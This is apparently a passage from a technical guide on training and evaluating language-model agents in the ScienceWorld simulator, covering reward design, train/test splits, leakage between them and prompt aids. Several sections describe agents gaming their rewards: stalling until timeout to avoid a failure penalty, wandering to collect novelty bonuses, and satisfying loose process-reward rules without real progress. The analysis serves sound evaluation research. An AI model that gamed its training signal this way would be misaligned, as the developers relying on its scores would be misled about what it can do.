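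An agent can learn a lot from this reward, even though it gives no partial credit. Lei and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and its success rate on ScienceWorld rose from 23.6% to 49.6%. Zhao and colleagues raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3% to 66.4% using GRPO with a reward for the final outcome alone. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on returns that included the -100 penalty, and their GRPO agent could have solved at most 67% of its episodes. The studies by Zhao and Liu differ in their tasks and training set-ups, so comparing them doesn't settle which reward is better.

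With completion-only rewards, a model that never solves a task learns nothing from it, however many groups of attempts it gets. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, 83% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure. That share falls to 34% when the chance of success is 5%, and to 8% when it is 1%.

Lei and colleagues reduced this problem with an earlier training stage that uses no science tasks. A program took random actions in ScienceWorld for 2,560 episodes and recorded the resulting descriptions. They selected 8,000 of these descriptions as targets, such as a greenhouse with the sink turned on. The agent earned a reward of 1 if it made the simulator print exactly the target text. The researchers discarded any group of attempts that all had the same outcome and sampled new groups, up to a limit, so the remaining groups came from targets that the agent could reach sometimes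 but not always.

Adding this practice before the usual training raised the final success rate from 49.6% to 55.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 52.1% to 56.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The agents that practised first also got up to 80 more training steps, which may explain part of the gain. Practice alone lowered the smaller model's success rate from 23.6% to 21.0%. Lei and colleagues suggest that exact targets were too sparse and difficult for a model of that size, so their remedy for sparse rewards can itself have rewards that are too sparse.

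*SGG-ReflAct* (2026), a study of agents that plan through subgoals, treats ScienceWorld's built-in success flags as unreliable and derives success from the progress rewards instead. If a flag wrongly marked an attempt as successful, training on that flag would reinforce an attempt that had not solved the task. Requiring a score of 100, as Lei and colleagues do, avoids relying on the flag.

### Rewarding the steps along the way

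A process reward depends on how the agent works as well as on the outcome. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLVMR* that rewarding only success can reinforce bad reasoning. An agent that wanders in circles and happens to find the answer gets the same reward as one that searched systematically, so GRPO reinforces the wandering too.

The agent built by Zhang and colleagues labels its own steps as planning, exploration or reflection. A program applies fixed rules to decide whether a labelled step helped, and adds the step's reward to the reward for the outcome. The researchers report fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, a simulator of household chores. According to Liu and colleagues, the method needs an initial round of supervised training so that the model produces the different kinds of reasoning.

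The drawback of process rewards is that developers have to decide what good reasoning looks like and write rules for it. If the rules are loose, the agent can earn rewards for steps that satisfy them without getting closer to a solution. A higher process reward therefore doesn't prove that the experiments are better, so developers also have to check the success rate.

Zhao and colleagues rewarded progress instead of styles of reasoning. For each task, they turned one successful expert run into an ordered list of milestones. After each command, a separate model with 32 billion parameters judged how far along the list the agent was. The agent gained reward for advancing and lost it for slipping back. Unlike ordinary GRPO, this method gives each step its own advantage, so a useful command can get credit even in an attempt that later fails.

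They compared this reward with an outcome-only reward, using the same settings and three training runs for each. On ScienceWorld, success rose from 51.6% to 55.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 66.4% to 74.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43.0% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B. This is some of the most direct evidence that step-by-step rewards help, because the reward and the way it assigns credit were the only intended differences. The reward helped even though the judge picked the right milestone only 70% of the time in a separate test on ScienceWorld, against 15% for random guessing.

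ScienceWorld's own score already measures progress without a judge. The main comparison did not include an agent rewarded step by step with that score, so it does not show whether the judge adds anything in this simulator. A judge would be more valuable in an environment without built-in points, though it would still need an expert run for every task and a large model running during training.

Rewarding progress can also change which behaviour is best. In the classical form of this technique, rewards for gaining progress and penalties for losing it cancel out over an episode, so the agent can't earn extra reward by going back and forth. Zhao and colleagues removed this cancellation because they wanted the reward to depend on when the agent made progress.

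Other methods obtain denser feedback in different ways:

- **Subtasks.** Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, split each task into subtasks. The part of the agent that chooses commands earns 1 for completing a subtask, and the part that chooses subtasks receives the simulator's rewards. The method requires expert demonstrations, which a language model divides into subtasks. Imitating those demonstrations was enough to beat earlier methods before any reinforcement learning, so the reward can't take all the credit.
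- **Shared situations.** GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, looks for moments when several attempts reached the same situation and compares what the agent did next. It needs no experts and no new rewards. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 49.6% with GRPO to 54.8%. It has nothing extra to compare if attempts rarely pass through the same situation.

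### Notes and novelty in EMPO²

EMPO² keeps the -100 penalty and tries to make the agent's next attempts different. When all eight attempts fail in the same way, the model learns nothing from their returns, but its notes on those attempts can still help later ones.

After each episode, the model writes a one-sentence note on what it learned and how far it was from finishing, which the program stores with the episode's score. When the agent is later in a similar situation, the program adds up to ten relevant notes to the prompt, starting with those from the highest-scoring episodes. The agent uses notes in only a quarter of its training rounds.

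A model can learn from an attempt made with notes in two ways. In an on-policy update, the notes stay in the prompt and the model gets better at using them. In an off-policy update, which Liu and colleagues choose two thirds of the time, the program removes the notes and trains the model on the same actions. The update still uses the advantage to make actions from good attempts more likely and those from bad attempts less likely. Off-policy updates can make training collapse because the model may assign a very low probability to an action without the notes, so Liu and colleagues ignore words whose probability falls below a threshold.

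The agent also gets a novelty bonus of 1/n for reaching a state, where n is the number of similar states already seen. When all eight attempts fail, the bonus can break the tie by favouring the one that explored most. As with idling, the danger is that GRPO rescales small differences, so even a small bonus can produce a large advantage in a tied group. The agent may then learn to wander instead of experimenting.

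Liu and colleagues ran several ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes:

| What they changed | Task type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removed off-policy updates, or on-policy updates with notes | Two task types | Worse learning in both cases |
| Used notes in 10%, 25%, 40% or 70% of rounds | Mixing a secondary paint colour | 10% was much worse; 40% and 70% learned faster at first, but 70% fluctuated later |
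| Made 30% to 95% of updates on attempts with notes off-policy | Powering a component | Both extremes did worse; 85% learned faster early on than the default of 67% |
| Halved or doubled the novelty bonus, or replaced it with another kind | Mixing a secondary paint colour | Similar final performance |
| Removed the novelty bonus | Mixing a secondary paint colour | Learning levelled off at a lower score |

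The results suggest that notes and the novelty bonus both matter, and that the bonus's exact form matters little. The agent did much worse with notes in only 10% of rounds, even though it still had the novelty bonus, so the bonus alone was probably not enough. But each test covers only one or two of the 18 task types, and training runs can differ by chance. The tests of the novelty bonus also used a task type that the full method had not mastered, since EMPO² averaged just 33.3 on mixing secondary colours.

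These experiments also leave the failure penalty unchanged. Plain GRPO might have explored more if the penalty for failure had been smaller, or if idling had also been penalized. We can't tell how much of EMPO²'s 42.7-point lead over GRPO would remain if GRPO were trained with a better-designed reward. GRPO with such a reward would be a useful baseline, because changing a reward takes a few lines of code, while EMPO² needs a memory, a retrieval system and two kinds of update.

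In EMPO², writing, storing and retrieving notes added about 50 seconds to each training iteration that used them, or 19% of the time spent generating attempts. The agent's replies also became longer. On the task of powering a component, EMPO² still learned faster than GRPO when the two were compared by training time.

### Choosing the reported measure separately

The best reward for training an agent may be a poor measure for reporting what it can do, and vice versa. A novelty bonus may help an agent learn, but visits to unfamiliar rooms should not count as scientific progress. Scoring failures at -100 can suit an evaluation even if training with that penalty produces an agent that does nothing.

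Deshpande and Zhao and colleagues train agents with clamped rewards or progress rewards, but report the share of tasks solved. Liu and colleagues report average returns on the same scale from -100 to 100 that they use in training. This is legitimate, but it would put an agent trained with completion-only rewards at a disadvantage, because nothing in its training discouraged failure. Likewise, an agent trained to avoid failure may look poor in a table of success rates.

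Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a common measure, calculated from the simulator's logs and fixed before training starts. The rewards themselves aren't comparable. An average of 0.3 under a clamped reward and an average return of 30 may come from very different behaviour, and adding a bonus raises the training curve even if the agent solves no new tasks.

### How to spot an agent that has only learned not to fail

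The average return can rise steeply while the agent gets no better at science. Consider 100 test episodes early in training and another 100 later on:

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal failures | 80 | 10 |
| Timeouts, averaging 10 points | 15 | 85 |
| Average return | -73.5 | 3.5 |

The average has risen by 77 points, but the agent solves exactly as many tasks as before. It fails less often and times out more often. A completion-only measure would show no improvement.

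Average scores on the four electricity task types in the study by Liu and colleagues could hide this pattern. The untrained model averaged -85.9, the model trained with GRPO 19.3, and the one trained with EMPO² 87.0. The untrained model must have ended at least 86% of these episodes in terminal failure, so the GRPO model clearly learned to avoid many fatal actions. Its average doesn't show whether it also learned to succeed, since 19.3 is consistent with any success rate from zero to about 60%. The EMPO² model couldn't have averaged 87.0 by avoiding failure alone.

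Developers can look for the pattern during training by plotting successes, terminal failures and timeouts separately at each checkpoint. A temporary rise in timeouts is not necessarily a problem, since an agent may need to learn to avoid terminal failures before it can succeed. It becomes a problem if timeouts level off and successes still haven't risen. At that point the agent's commands are worth reading, because an agent that avoids the focus action or keeps looking around the same room is probably trying to avoid losing points.

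A developer can confirm the diagnosis by checking which attempts in the training groups receive positive advantages. If most are attempts that ran out of steps with few points, the algorithm is teaching the agent to stall. The developer can then continue training from the same checkpoint with two different rewards, one that keeps the -100 penalty and one that penalizes idling or rewards only completion. If successes rise only under the new reward, the penalty was keeping the agent from succeeding. If they stay flat under both, the agent probably can't yet find or carry out a solution, and changing the penalty won't fix that.

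## Choosing which variations to train on and which to test on

An agent might score 100 on a ScienceWorld task because it can do the experiment, or because it has memorised the commands that worked in training. Evaluators therefore test agents on variations not used in training. What a good score shows depends on how much the test variations differ from the training ones, which varies a lot between studies that use ScienceWorld.

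### What changes from one variation to the next

Besides the starting room and the contents of the house, Wang and colleagues vary something specific to each topic:

| Topic | What differs between variations |
|---|---|
| Changes of state | The substance, and whether devices such as the stove work |
| Measurement | The substance and the temperature threshold |
| Electrical circuits | The components available, the wire colours and the objects the circuit must include |
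| Classification | The location and description of the answer box |
| Growing plants | The type of seed and where the soil is |
| Chemistry | The substance or colour to produce |
| Life spans | Which animals are in the house |
| Life stages | The plant or animal |
| Forces | The angles of the planes or their surface materials |
| Genetics | The trait under investigation |

Some of these changes are much harder for an agent than others. An agent that learned to boil water may have to boil lead in the test, possibly with a broken stove, whereas an agent that learned to find an animal has to find an animal again and put it in a different box.

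The results in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* partly follow this pattern. EMPO² averaged 100 on the four classification task types and the three on life spans. It averaged 41.5 on the five task types in chemistry and life stages, where a new variation asks for a different product or living thing. These five also take more commands to solve, so the new content may not be what held the agent back. The agent's scores on its training variations would help to separate the two explanations. Equally low scores there would mean that the experiments were too hard for it, while high scores would mean that it had failed to generalise.

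### The official division

For each task type, Wang and colleagues assigned half of the variations to a training set, a quarter to a development set and a quarter to a test set. That makes 3,589 training, 1,799 development and 1,819 test variations in total. Developers use the development set to choose settings and compare versions of an agent, and keep the test set for the final measurement.

Wang and colleagues sorted the variations before dividing them, so that some substances, animals and plants would appear only in the development and test sets. *Sub-goal Distillation* (2024), a study of small language agents, describes the division the same way. Both held-out sets therefore contain items absent from the training set, which matters for the labels that later studies gave them.

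The sorting also means the variations aren't in random order. A researcher who takes the first few of each task type may get an unusually uniform set, in which the same substance or animal keeps recurring. A random sample with a published seed would avoid this without extra work.

Zhao and colleagues trained on the official training variations and tested on the official test variations. Many other studies use smaller sets, because running a large language model through 1,819 episodes is slow and expensive. Lin and colleagues tested on at most the first 10 test variations of each task type, 270 in all. They also reduced the training set to 2,157 variations, because the friction, genetics and conductivity task types have so many variations that they would otherwise have dominated it.

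### Seen and unseen test sets

Many papers report separate ScienceWorld scores for "seen" and "unseen" scenarios. The practice seems to come from *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a training method called ETO. In ETO, an agent first imitates expert transcripts, then attempts the training tasks itself, and finally learns to prefer the expert's attempt to its own wherever the two scored differently.

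Song and colleagues used the official development set as their seen test set and the official test set as their unseen one. *MPO* (2025), a study of agents that follow a general plan, did the same. But the development set also contains substances, animals and plants that are missing from training, so the agent hasn't met everything in the "seen" set. Song and colleagues define a seen set as a held-out set whose task types appeared in training, a definition that their unseen set also meets.

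Their results suggest that the two sets do differ in practice. GPT-4, which they did not train on the simulator, averaged 64.8 on the seen set and 64.4 on the unseen set, so neither set seems to be harder in itself. The agents they trained by imitation did noticeably worse on the unseen set:

| Base model | Imitation only: seen | Imitation only: unseen | ETO: seen | ETO: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
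| Llama-2-7B | 67.4 | 53.0 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.1 | 57.6 | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 52.2 | 68.5 | 62.5 |

For agents trained by imitation alone, the gap between the two sets was 10 to 15 points. ETO narrowed it for all three base models, which is good evidence that learning from failed attempts helped the agents handle new material.

However, the gap disappears in the success rates in Song and colleagues' appendix, where the Llama-2-7B agent trained by imitation solved 70.6% of the seen variations and 73.5% of the unseen ones. If every success had earned full marks, the average score on the unseen variations would have been at least 73.5. It was 53.0, so the successful episodes can have averaged at most 72 points. Song and colleagues relied on the simulator's own signal to count successes, and they note that it can report success when the score is below the maximum.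 The average scores are probably the safer guide here.

The size of the unseen set is also unclear. Song and colleagues list 1,483 training, 194 seen and 241 unseen variations. Later studies report the same numbers of training and seen variations, but either 211 or 151 unseen ones.

None of these three numbers follows from the rule in the paper. Song and colleagues write that they took at most 10 test variations per task type, as Lin and colleagues did, and left out "Task-9 and Task-10" because the solutions were too long. In Lin and colleagues' numbering, those are the forces and genetics topics, which account for 29 and 20 of the 270 test variations. Removing both leaves 221. Removing only forces leaves 241, so the published figure may still include genetics. A one-digit typo could have turned 241 into 211, and dropping six more task types with 10 variations each would reduce 211 to 151,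 but these are guesses. Until someone publishes the lists of test variations, readers can't assume that two scores on "the unseen set" come from the same episodes.

*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) uses "seen" in yet another sense, to describe tasks, or variations of tasks, that the agent learned from in training. The study trained simple classifiers to predict from an agent's internal activity whether it would succeed or fail. They reached up to 100% accuracy in most tests on the 360 seen tasks, though a high score on such a set could come from memory alone. On the 165 unseen tasks, they were usually good but in one case did no better than chance.

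### Five variations for training and 20 for testing

Liu and colleagues trained on the first five variations of each task type and tested on "20 unseen test variants". With 18 task types, that makes 90 training variations, compared with 2,157 for Lin and colleagues. An agent trained on so few variations faces a harder test of generalisation than one trained on hundreds of similar cases.

The plan needs at least 25 variations per task type, and four of the 18 have fewer:

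| Task type | Variations in all | Left after five for training | Official test variations | EMPO² average | GRPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powering a component | 20 | 15 | 5 | 94.3 | 15.1 |
| Powering a component, renewable or not | 20 | 15 | 5 | 92.6 | 24.6 |
| Life stages of a plant | 14 | 9 | 5 | 36.2 | 17.9 |
| Life stages of an animal | 10 | 5 | 4 | 56.3 | 39.5 |

If "test variants" means variations from the official test set, the problem affects more task types. Seven of the 18 have fewer than 20 test variations, including the three chemistry types, which have only eight or nine each.

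Liu and colleagues do not explain in the paper or its appendices how they dealt with this. They may have tested on fewer variations, which would only add noise. They may have run some variations more than once, in which case the results rest on fewer than 20 distinct cases. Or they may have included some training variations in the test, which would inflate the scores. A list of the variation numbers behind each average would show which of these happened.

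Excluding the four task types barely changes the overall comparison. EMPO² then averages 77.6 and GRPO 35.7, a lead of 41.9 points instead of 42.7. The uncertainty matters more for claims about single task types. Liu and colleagues' main example is powering a component, which they use for their learning curves and their comparison of training times. At most 15 of its variations can have been new to the agent.

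### How the averages weight different experiments

An average over all 7,207 variations would give 19% of the weight to the task on the friction of named surfaces and 0.14% to the task on an animal's life stages. A random sample of 100 official test variations would usually not include the life-stages task.

This can decide which agent comes out ahead. Lin and colleagues compared Reflexion with their own agent, SwiftSage, in which a small model trained on expert transcripts chooses most commands and GPT-4 takes over when it gets stuck. The table shows the two agents' scores on the largest and the smallest task type, with two ways of combining them:

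| | Reflexion | SwiftSage |
|---|---|---|
| Friction of named surfaces (1,386 variations) | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Life stages of an animal (10 variations) | 8.0 | 68.5 |
| Average over the two task types | 54.0 | 69.3 |
| Average weighted by number of variations | 99.3 | 70.0 |

SwiftSage beats Reflexion by 15 points if both task types count equally, but Reflexion wins by 29 if every variation counts equally. Reflexion's extra attempts may have helped it on friction. Weighting by the number of variations makes the average almost entirely a friction score. That would suit someone who expected to run 139 friction experiments for every one on life stages, but the number of variations reflects how many combinations of surfaces the designers could generate, not how much each experiment matters.

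Lin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all averaged over task types. Song and colleagues averaged over episodes, but their cap of 10 variations per task type keeps the weights fairly even. Under this cap, the largest task types count two and a half times as much as the smallest, which has four test variations.

An average over task types also has a weakness, because it gives a lot of weight to each episode in a task type with few variations. If a task type has only four test variations and an agent gets lucky on one, scoring 100 instead of 0, the agent's average over 30 task types rises by 0.8 points.

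Averaging over task types is also somewhat arbitrary, because the designers split some topics into four types and others into two. In Liu and colleagues' results, the classification and life-span tasks that EMPO² mastered make up seven of the 18 task types. Averaging within each topic first, and then over the six topics, lowers EMPO²'s score from 75.9 to 71.1 and GRPO's from 33.2 to 31.5. The difference is small in this case, but letting readers check it is a good reason to publish the results for each task type.

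Leaving out a task type gives it a weight of zero. Liu and colleagues mention 19 tasks in their text but report results for 18. The 12 tasks missing from their results involve changes of state, growing plants, forces, genetics and measuring the melting point of an unknown substance. These are the same 12 that Lin and colleagues classify as long, with expert solutions that average more than 50 commands.

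An average over these 18 task types is therefore not comparable with an average over all 30. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, ReAct, an agent that writes out its reasoning between commands, averaged 36.4 over all 30 task types. Its average over only the 18 shorter ones would have been 46.7.

### New variations, new task types and new environments

Researchers often call an agent's success on held-out tests "generalisation", which can mean that the agent handles new variations of experiments it has practised, kinds of experiment it has never practised, or a different environment. Success on new variations does not prove that the agent can handle the other two.

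Most ScienceWorld results come from testing agents on new variations of familiar task types. Every task type in the official test set also appears in the training set, so an agent can pass by learning 30 procedures and adapting each one to new objects. That is enough for some purposes, such as work in a laboratory that always runs the same few procedures on new samples and may not need an agent that can handle new task types.

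To test the second claim, an evaluator has to hold out whole task types. *MTRouter* (2026), a study of choosing which language model should handle each turn of a task, used 13 task types for training and 12 others for what it calls out-of-distribution testing. It used up to 30 variations of each task type and split them at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

Each of the 12 held-out task types closely resembles one of the 13 training types. For example, the agent is tested on freezing after training on boiling and melting, and on finding the shortest-lived animal after training on finding the longest-lived one. In another held-out task type, the agent can change the state of a substance in any way it likes, so it could succeed by melting it, as it did in training. The test therefore measures transfer to similar experiments. A stricter version would hold out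 a whole topic, such as electricity, and train on the other nine.

*MTRouter* splits the variations within each task type at random, so one variation can be in the training set and another with the same substance in the test set. The official division protects against this overlap, so the score on new variations may be higher with the random split than it would be on the official test set.

### The transfer tests of EMPO²

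Liu and colleagues also tested transfer between task types. They took agents trained on one task type and gave them another:

- from the life stages of an animal to finding the shortest-lived animal
- from finding the longest-lived animal to testing conductivity
- from testing conductivity to a chemistry task.

(The text labels the last target "Chemistry (test-conductivity)", apparently a misprint, so it isn't clear from the description which chemistry task it was.)

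The agents started with no notes on the new task. Over the next 10 steps they built up notes as EMPO² agents do in training, but their parameters stayed fixed. EMPO² did better than GRPO even before it had any notes, and with notes it improved by an average of 136% across the three transfers. GRPO improved in some cases and failed to adapt in others, sometimes scoring below the untrained model.

The head start before any notes is more direct evidence of transfer than the later improvement, since it reflects only what each agent had learned on the old task. EMPO² had practised using notes throughout its training, while GRPO had never seen any, so part of EMPO²'s later advantage may come from skill at reading notes rather than from applying what it knew about life spans to conductivity. A version of GRPO that had practised with notes on the old task would be a fairer comparison.

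Liu and colleagues call the findings preliminary, with good reason. Three transfers are a small sample of the 306 possible ones among 18 task types. The 136% figure is hard to interpret because scores can be negative, so the scores before and after would be more informative. It is also unclear from the description whether the agents were scored on the same variations that their notes were about. If they were, the later scores partly measure how well an agent does on repeated attempts at a known problem.

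The new task also takes place in the same simulator, so an agent trained on life-span tasks and tested on conductivity has already learned the floor plan, the commands and the danger of focusing on the wrong object. Much of what it carries over may be this general knowledge of ScienceWorld rather than skill at experimenting, and the test can't separate the two.

Deshpande comes closer to the third claim. The model that imitates environments in that study trained on data from nine others, with ScienceWorld left out entirely, so ScienceWorld was new to it. But the agents then practised in its imitation of ScienceWorld before they took the test. Their gains are evidence that the imitating model generalised to a new environment. They don't show that an agent trained elsewhere could walk into ScienceWorld and succeed. (Transfer from ScienceWorld to other simulators raises further questions.)

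### How test variations leak into training

Carefully separating training and test variations is of little use if information about the test variations reaches the agent or its developers by another route. Such leaks are often accidental and rarely show in the final results table.

The most common misuse of test variations is probably choosing a checkpoint with them. Developers save copies of an agent during training, and reporting the copy with the best test score tends to overstate the agent's ability, because scores vary by chance and the highest is partly due to luck. If a developer measures an agent 100 times during training, its true ability stays constant, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the best score will be about 12 or 13 points above the agent's true level.

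Wang and colleagues tested their reinforcement-learning agents on 10 random test variations every 1,000 training steps and reported the average of the last tenth of these measurements. Because this rule did not depend on the scores, frequent testing did not inflate their results. Lin and colleagues used the development set as intended, to choose the training settings for their small model.

Liu and colleagues tried three learning rates and two lengths of training for Retrospex and kept the combination with "the best performance", but they do not specify which variations they measured it on. If they used the test variations, the published score for Retrospex is somewhat too high, which would make EMPO²'s lead look smaller than it is. They also varied two settings of EMPO² on task types that appear in the final results. Choosing those settings on the test variations would favour EMPO², but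 it could hardly explain a lead of more than 40 points, since several of the settings they tried worked about equally well.

Combining material from different studies can cause a leak even if each study was careful. Liu and colleagues trained their version of Retrospex on recorded episodes from the original Retrospex project, which divided the variations differently, so those recordings could include some of the 20 test variations. This would again help Retrospex and not EMPO². An evaluator who reuses another study's transcripts or trained model has to compare the variation numbers, because "training" in a file name refers to that study's division.

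Worked examples in the prompt could also reveal answers if they come from test variations. Many agents see one or two examples before they start. Lin and colleagues took theirs from training variations of the same task type. Liu and colleagues included the commands from two successful experiments on similar tasks, but didn't give their source. GRPO and EMPO² had the same prompt, so the examples are unlikely to explain the difference between their scores, though they could have raised both.

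In the classification task types, even a demonstration from the training set contains nearly the whole solution to any other variation, because only the box and the surroundings change. Using such demonstrations is legitimate, but the resulting score measures how well an agent adapts an example. Also reporting a score without demonstrations would show how much the agent depends on them.

Hand-written rules can leak information from the test set through the developer. Suppose a developer watches an agent fail on test variations, notices that it keeps focusing on the wrong object, and adds a rule to block that command. The rule gives the agent information from the test set, even though the agent never trained on it. The same rule would be fine if the developer had written it after watching the agent fail on training variations. Readers can't tell from the rule which variations prompted it,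 so a study has to state which ones its authors looked at while writing it. The same goes for changes to a prompt's wording.

The last route is harder to close. Wang and colleagues provide expert solutions for all variations, including those in the test set, so that others can train agents by imitation. A developer who downloads these transcripts has to filter out the development and test variations before training. The simulator has also been public since 2022, so a language model could have been trained on web text containing some of the solutions before any evaluator divided the variations. None of the studies discussed here reports evidence that this happened. An evaluator could test for it by writing a few new variations, with solutions that have never been online, and comparing an agent's scores on them with its scores on official test variations of similar difficulty.

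## Choosing the actions, hints and step limit the agent gets

Two agents can play the same test variations under very different conditions. One may pick each command from a list of valid commands, while the other has to write its own and find out which ones the simulator accepts. Evaluators also decide whether to simplify the simulated house, what advice to put in the prompt and how many commands to allow. Most of these choices remove the need for some skill, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

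### Picking from a list or writing free text

An agent with ScienceWorld's list of valid commands doesn't have to guess the simulator's wording or keep track of which objects are within reach.

Wang and colleagues used the list for three of their five agents. DRRN, the small agent trained by reinforcement learning, rated the commands on the list and chose among them. The two imitation models each wrote 16 commands, and a program ran the highest-ranked one that also appeared on the list. Wang and colleagues added this filter because the models wrote so many invalid or useless commands that they scored zero without it. The published average of 0.08 is therefore the score of the model and the filter together.

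An agent without the list may still get other help. Instead of writing free text, KG-A2C filled in templates such as "open" followed by an object, and a program supplied the objects by extracting them from the room description and the inventory. If the agent chose "apple" and there were two apples, the program picked one at random.

The list of commands can give away part of a method. When a fork and a battery are both within reach, for example, the commands for connecting them should be on the list, so an agent that wouldn't have thought of wiring up a fork can get the idea from it. But having the list doesn't make the experiments easy. An agent that picked from it at random had an average score of 0.03 over the 30 task types, or 0.01 with the task of finding a non-living thing excluded.

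With free text, the evaluator must decide how to turn a model's reply into a command. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 122 text-game tasks that includes 30 from ScienceWorld, sends the reply to the game word for word. Several of Anthropic's Claude models wrote a command and then kept going, inventing the game's response and their own next moves. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on text adventures written for human players, the model did this in 478 of 1,100 replies. It averaged 5.3% with free text and 38.9% on the same games when it submitted each command through a tool, in a separate field that holds only the command.

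The tool made little difference for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 91.0 on ScienceWorld with it and 92.0 without it. A low score can thus come from formatting alone, and reading a few dozen raw replies is usually enough to notice the problem.

### Making the house easier

Wang and colleagues describe an "easy" mode that turns on all five of ScienceWorld's optional simplifications. Their examples are an action for teleporting to any room, flower pots that water themselves, and containers that are open from the start.

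An agent that can teleport doesn't need to find a route. In a transcript from Cui and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to melt lead. It walks from the kitchen through the hallway to the workshop, picks up a metal pot containing the lead, and types "go kitchen", although the workshop's only door leads to the hallway. This mistake might never have shown up if the agent had been able to teleport. Teleporting also saves commands, which matters when the step limit is tight.

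Starting with containers open removes part of the search, because the contents of the fridge and cupboard appear in the first description of the kitchen. Starting with doors open removes less, mainly the command needed to open each one.

With self-watering pots, the agent doesn't have to water plants during experiments. This matters most in the genetics tasks, where the agent has to grow two generations before it can draw a conclusion. Returning repeatedly to the same chore is one of the harder parts of these tasks, and the pots let the agent do well without it.

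Naming the "easy" preset isn't enough to describe what an agent got. Wang and colleagues included open containers in the 2022 version, but their instructions for a later release don't list the preset's contents, so evaluators can't safely assume that it still opens containers. An evaluator can check by starting an episode with the preset and looking around the kitchen. If the fridge is closed, the preset leaves containers shut. Publishing the simulator's version number and the name of each active simplification would spare readers this check.

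The same instructions use the easy preset in their example command for running a random agent. A developer who builds on that example could test in a simplified house without meaning to.

### What to put in the prompt

Cui and colleagues give the model a three-sentence prompt with instructions to finish a text-based game with the highest score, reply with a single short phrase, and try the "help" command when stuck. The model learns everything else, including the task, from the game.

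The prompt in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* contains much more:

- the commands from two successful experiments on similar tasks
- the formats of all possible commands
- the objects the agent is carrying
- advice to look around in unfamiliar rooms and to try different actions when unsure
- a list of the only objects the agent may focus on, with advice not to focus on containers.

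An agent that is given the command formats doesn't have to guess how to word its commands, but it still has to decide what to do and which objects to use. Worked examples leave it less to decide, because it can adapt a procedure instead of inventing one.

If the prompt gave the location of every object, the agent could skip most of the search, and the task would test less of its knowledge of where things are usually found. Wang and colleagues expect agents to know that water comes from a sink and that orange juice is usually in the fridge. Some task descriptions already give hints about location, such as saying that the metal fork is "around the kitchen".

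The list of permitted focus targets is unusual because it concerns an action that can end the episode. In a circuit task, it probably adds little information because the task description already mentions the bulb, though it may prevent careless mistakes. In a life-span task, where the agent answers by focusing on an animal, a list containing only the correct animal would give away the answer, while a list of every animal in the house would still leave the agent to work out which one lives longest. The published prompt has a blank where the list goes, so readers can't tell which version the agent saw.

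The contents of the list matter most on the classification and life-span tasks, where EMPO² had perfect average scores. GRPO did much worse on these tasks with the same prompt, so the list alone can't explain why EMPO² did better. If the list did contain answers, the GRPO agent often failed to use them. But it would be unfair to compare EMPO²'s perfect scores with those of an agent that had no list.

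To measure the effect of the list, an evaluator could train one agent with it and another without it, then compare how often each ends in terminal failure. Removing the list only at test time would require training only one agent, but it would also test how well the agent handles an unfamiliar prompt. The list doesn't prevent every fatal focus action. In the red light bulb example, the agent named the right object and still failed.

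### How much the help is worth

Cui and colleagues distinguish privileged information, which the agent cannot obtain inside the game (such as the list of valid commands), from domain information, which it could discover by playing (such as the command formats that appear when it types "help").

In their first experiment on the subject, they tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on ten cooking games from TextWorld, another text-based simulator. They did not train the model. They gave it the kinds of help that other projects include in their prompts:

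| Project whose help the prompt contained | What the model received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TALES | None of the help below | 18% |
| BALROG, a benchmark built on games | Command formats and rules of the game | 28% |
| Intelligent Go-Explore, an exploration method | Command formats and rules of the game | 28% |
| AgentBoard | Command formats | 32% |
| verl-agent, a library for training agents | List of valid commands | 39% |

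Giving the agent the list of valid commands more than doubled the score, and the command formats alone added 14 points. Adding rules to the formats, such as that the player can only cook in the kitchen, brought no visible benefit. With only ten games, the difference between 28% and 32% could easily be chance.

In the second experiment, Cui and colleagues studied help during training by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning in four simulators, including ScienceWorld. One version of the agent had no help, another had the text of the "help" command in its prompt, and a third had the list of valid commands. They kept a history of up to 50 steps in the prompt, tested on games the agent had not trained on, and averaged the results over three training runs.

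| Simulator | Effect of the help text | Effect of the list of valid commands |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Better | Much better |
| TextWorldExpress | No change, because "help" only repeats the task | Much better |
| TextWorld | Better | No similar improvement |
| ScienceWorld | Better | Worse |

According to Cui and colleagues, such help can inflate success rates by up to 60%, but in ScienceWorld the list of valid commands did harm. They suggest this is because the list includes commands that make the task impossible to complete, without marking them as dangerous, and because it can grow so long that it fills the prompt with useless information. Training with the list in ScienceWorld took about 54 hours on average, compared with 22 hours for each of the other two versions.

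This seems to contradict the 2022 results, in which the imitation models scored nothing without the list, but the agents used the list differently. A program used it to filter the imitation models' suggestions, so those models never had to process it. DRRN rated the commands on it. Qwen3-8B had to process the whole list at every step, along with a long history. An evaluator who reports that an agent "had access to valid actions" should therefore also explain how the agent used them.

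The ScienceWorld result is not strong evidence that lists are harmful in general. Qwen3-8B had little success there and barely improved during training, so the comparison is between low scores. Cui and colleagues also didn't test their two explanations separately. Shortening the list while keeping the fatal commands on it would help tell them apart.

Cui and colleagues use these experiments to criticise other benchmarks and tools. They say that BALROG and verl-agent leak privileged information into the prompt and that AgentBoard changes the tasks to make them more manageable. They argue that these choices inflate scores, produce inconsistent results across similar environments, and can make weak models look almost as good as strong ones.

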